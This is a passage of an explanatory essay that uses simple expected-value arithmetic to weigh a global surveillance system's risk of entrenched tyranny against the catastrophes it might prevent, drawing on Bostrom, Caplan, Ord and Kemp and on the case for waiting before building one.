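Devastation at Bostrom's threshold, such as the death of 15% of the world's people, would be horrifying, but civilization could recover from it, whereas recovery from lock-in is very unlikely.

One way to compare devastation and tyranny is to count the good years each destroys. Suppose devastation makes life half as good for the century it takes to recover, a loss of 50 good years. Suppose tyranny also makes life half as good, but for longer. If it lasts a thousand years, the loss is 500 good years and k is 10. If it lasts a million, k is 10,000, and with the d and e of the starting example, the system would be worth having only if t were below 0.0005%.

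However, some devastation might not be recoverable. Let r be the chance that it leads to extinction or permanent collapse, and suppose this is exactly as bad as the tyranny. If D is the loss from recoverable devastation and L the loss from tyranny, then

k = L / ((1 − r) × D + r × L)

With an r of only 1%, k for a million-year tyranny falls from 10,000 to about 99. However long the tyranny lasts, k cannot exceed 1/r, so for k to be below 5 in a very long future, r must be at least about 20%. On these assumptions, the case for the system depends heavily on devastation being fairly likely to end civilization for good.

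Someone who cares mainly about people living in the next century would get a different answer. Over 100 years, the tyranny and the devastation each eliminate 50 good years, so k is 1, and counting the 1.2 billion deaths would bring it below 1. Much of the disagreement about a surveillance state is therefore about how much the distant future matters.

### Where the writers disagree

Bostrom does not give values for these numbers. In these terms, he argues that d could be very high, and that a system could be worth having even if it raised t.

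Caplan puts d much lower and t much higher. Writing on Econlib in 2008 about *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he said that of all the dangers in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause. He fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could become the excuse for a world government, and suggests that "unification itself is the greater threat". He also argues that inaction is underrated, because countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth. Their success is weak evidence about engineered pandemics, since a country can correct a bad economic policy later. His view of the dangers also predates most of the progress in AI that now worries forecasters.

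In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, because each destroys humanity's long-term potential. In an "enforced" dystopia, such as a global totalitarian state, a small group imposes a world that most people do not want. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He gives no separate figure for dystopia.

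For Ord, k is very large when devastation is recoverable and much closer to 1 when it is not. He wants stronger international cooperation but warns that a politically uniform world with a single point of control could increase existential risk overall.

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, mainly disputes e. His *Goliath's Curse* (2025) uses "Goliath" for a society built on domination, in which a few people control others' labor and resources. Goliaths grow where rulers can seize a resource such as grain and monopolize weapons, and where people cannot easily leave. Kemp argues that rising inequality and elite competition then make them fragile. Ordinary people were sometimes better off after past collapses, but he expects a modern one to be global and far worse.

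Kemp argues that the gravest dangers today come mostly from a small number of powerful states and companies, including those that build nuclear weapons and advanced AI. A surveillance system run by the same powers might do little to restrain them, and could make them more dangerous. In that case e would be small or negative, while t would be high. Kemp would rather spread power more widely, for example through citizens' assemblies and limits on personal wealth.

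This objection is strong where the danger comes from arms races, since the people making the dangerous decisions might also control the cameras. It is weaker where the danger comes from "easy nukes". If anybody could destroy a city with glass and a battery, a more equal society might produce fewer people who wanted to, but it could not stop those who still did.

### The value of waiting

Nobody has to decide today whether to build a complete system. A stable singleton may be impossible to undo, but people who wait can still build the system later. They might also learn more about d or find a design with a lower t.

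In the starting example, d is about 1% per decade, so waiting ten years leaves a preventable 0.5% chance of devastation. If the delay lets designers halve t from 1% to 0.5%, then with a k of 5 it is worth as much as avoiding a 2.5% chance of devastation. Waiting is clearly better, and would be even if it reduced t by only slightly more than 0.1 percentage points.

Bostrom replies that governments may not use the time well, and may build something worse after a disaster. Suppose a crisis during the decade would make them rush out a system with a t of 3%. If c is the chance of such a crisis, the expected harm from waiting is 0.5% plus 5 × 2% × c, and the expected benefit falls to 2.5% × (1 − c). The two are equal when c is 16%, so waiting is better only if the chance of a crisis is lower than that. This threshold depends heavily on guesses, but Bostrom is right that the quality of the system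 people would otherwise build matters a great deal.

Waiting can also remove options, since inspecting data centers will stop working if dangerous AI no longer requires them. That is a reason to prepare inspections soon, but it doesn't justify making people wear cameras around their necks.

The NSA's phone records program, which the government built in secret after September 11, gives Bostrom's reply some support. But its long survival suggests that a system built calmly and kept on standby could be just as hard to dismantle.
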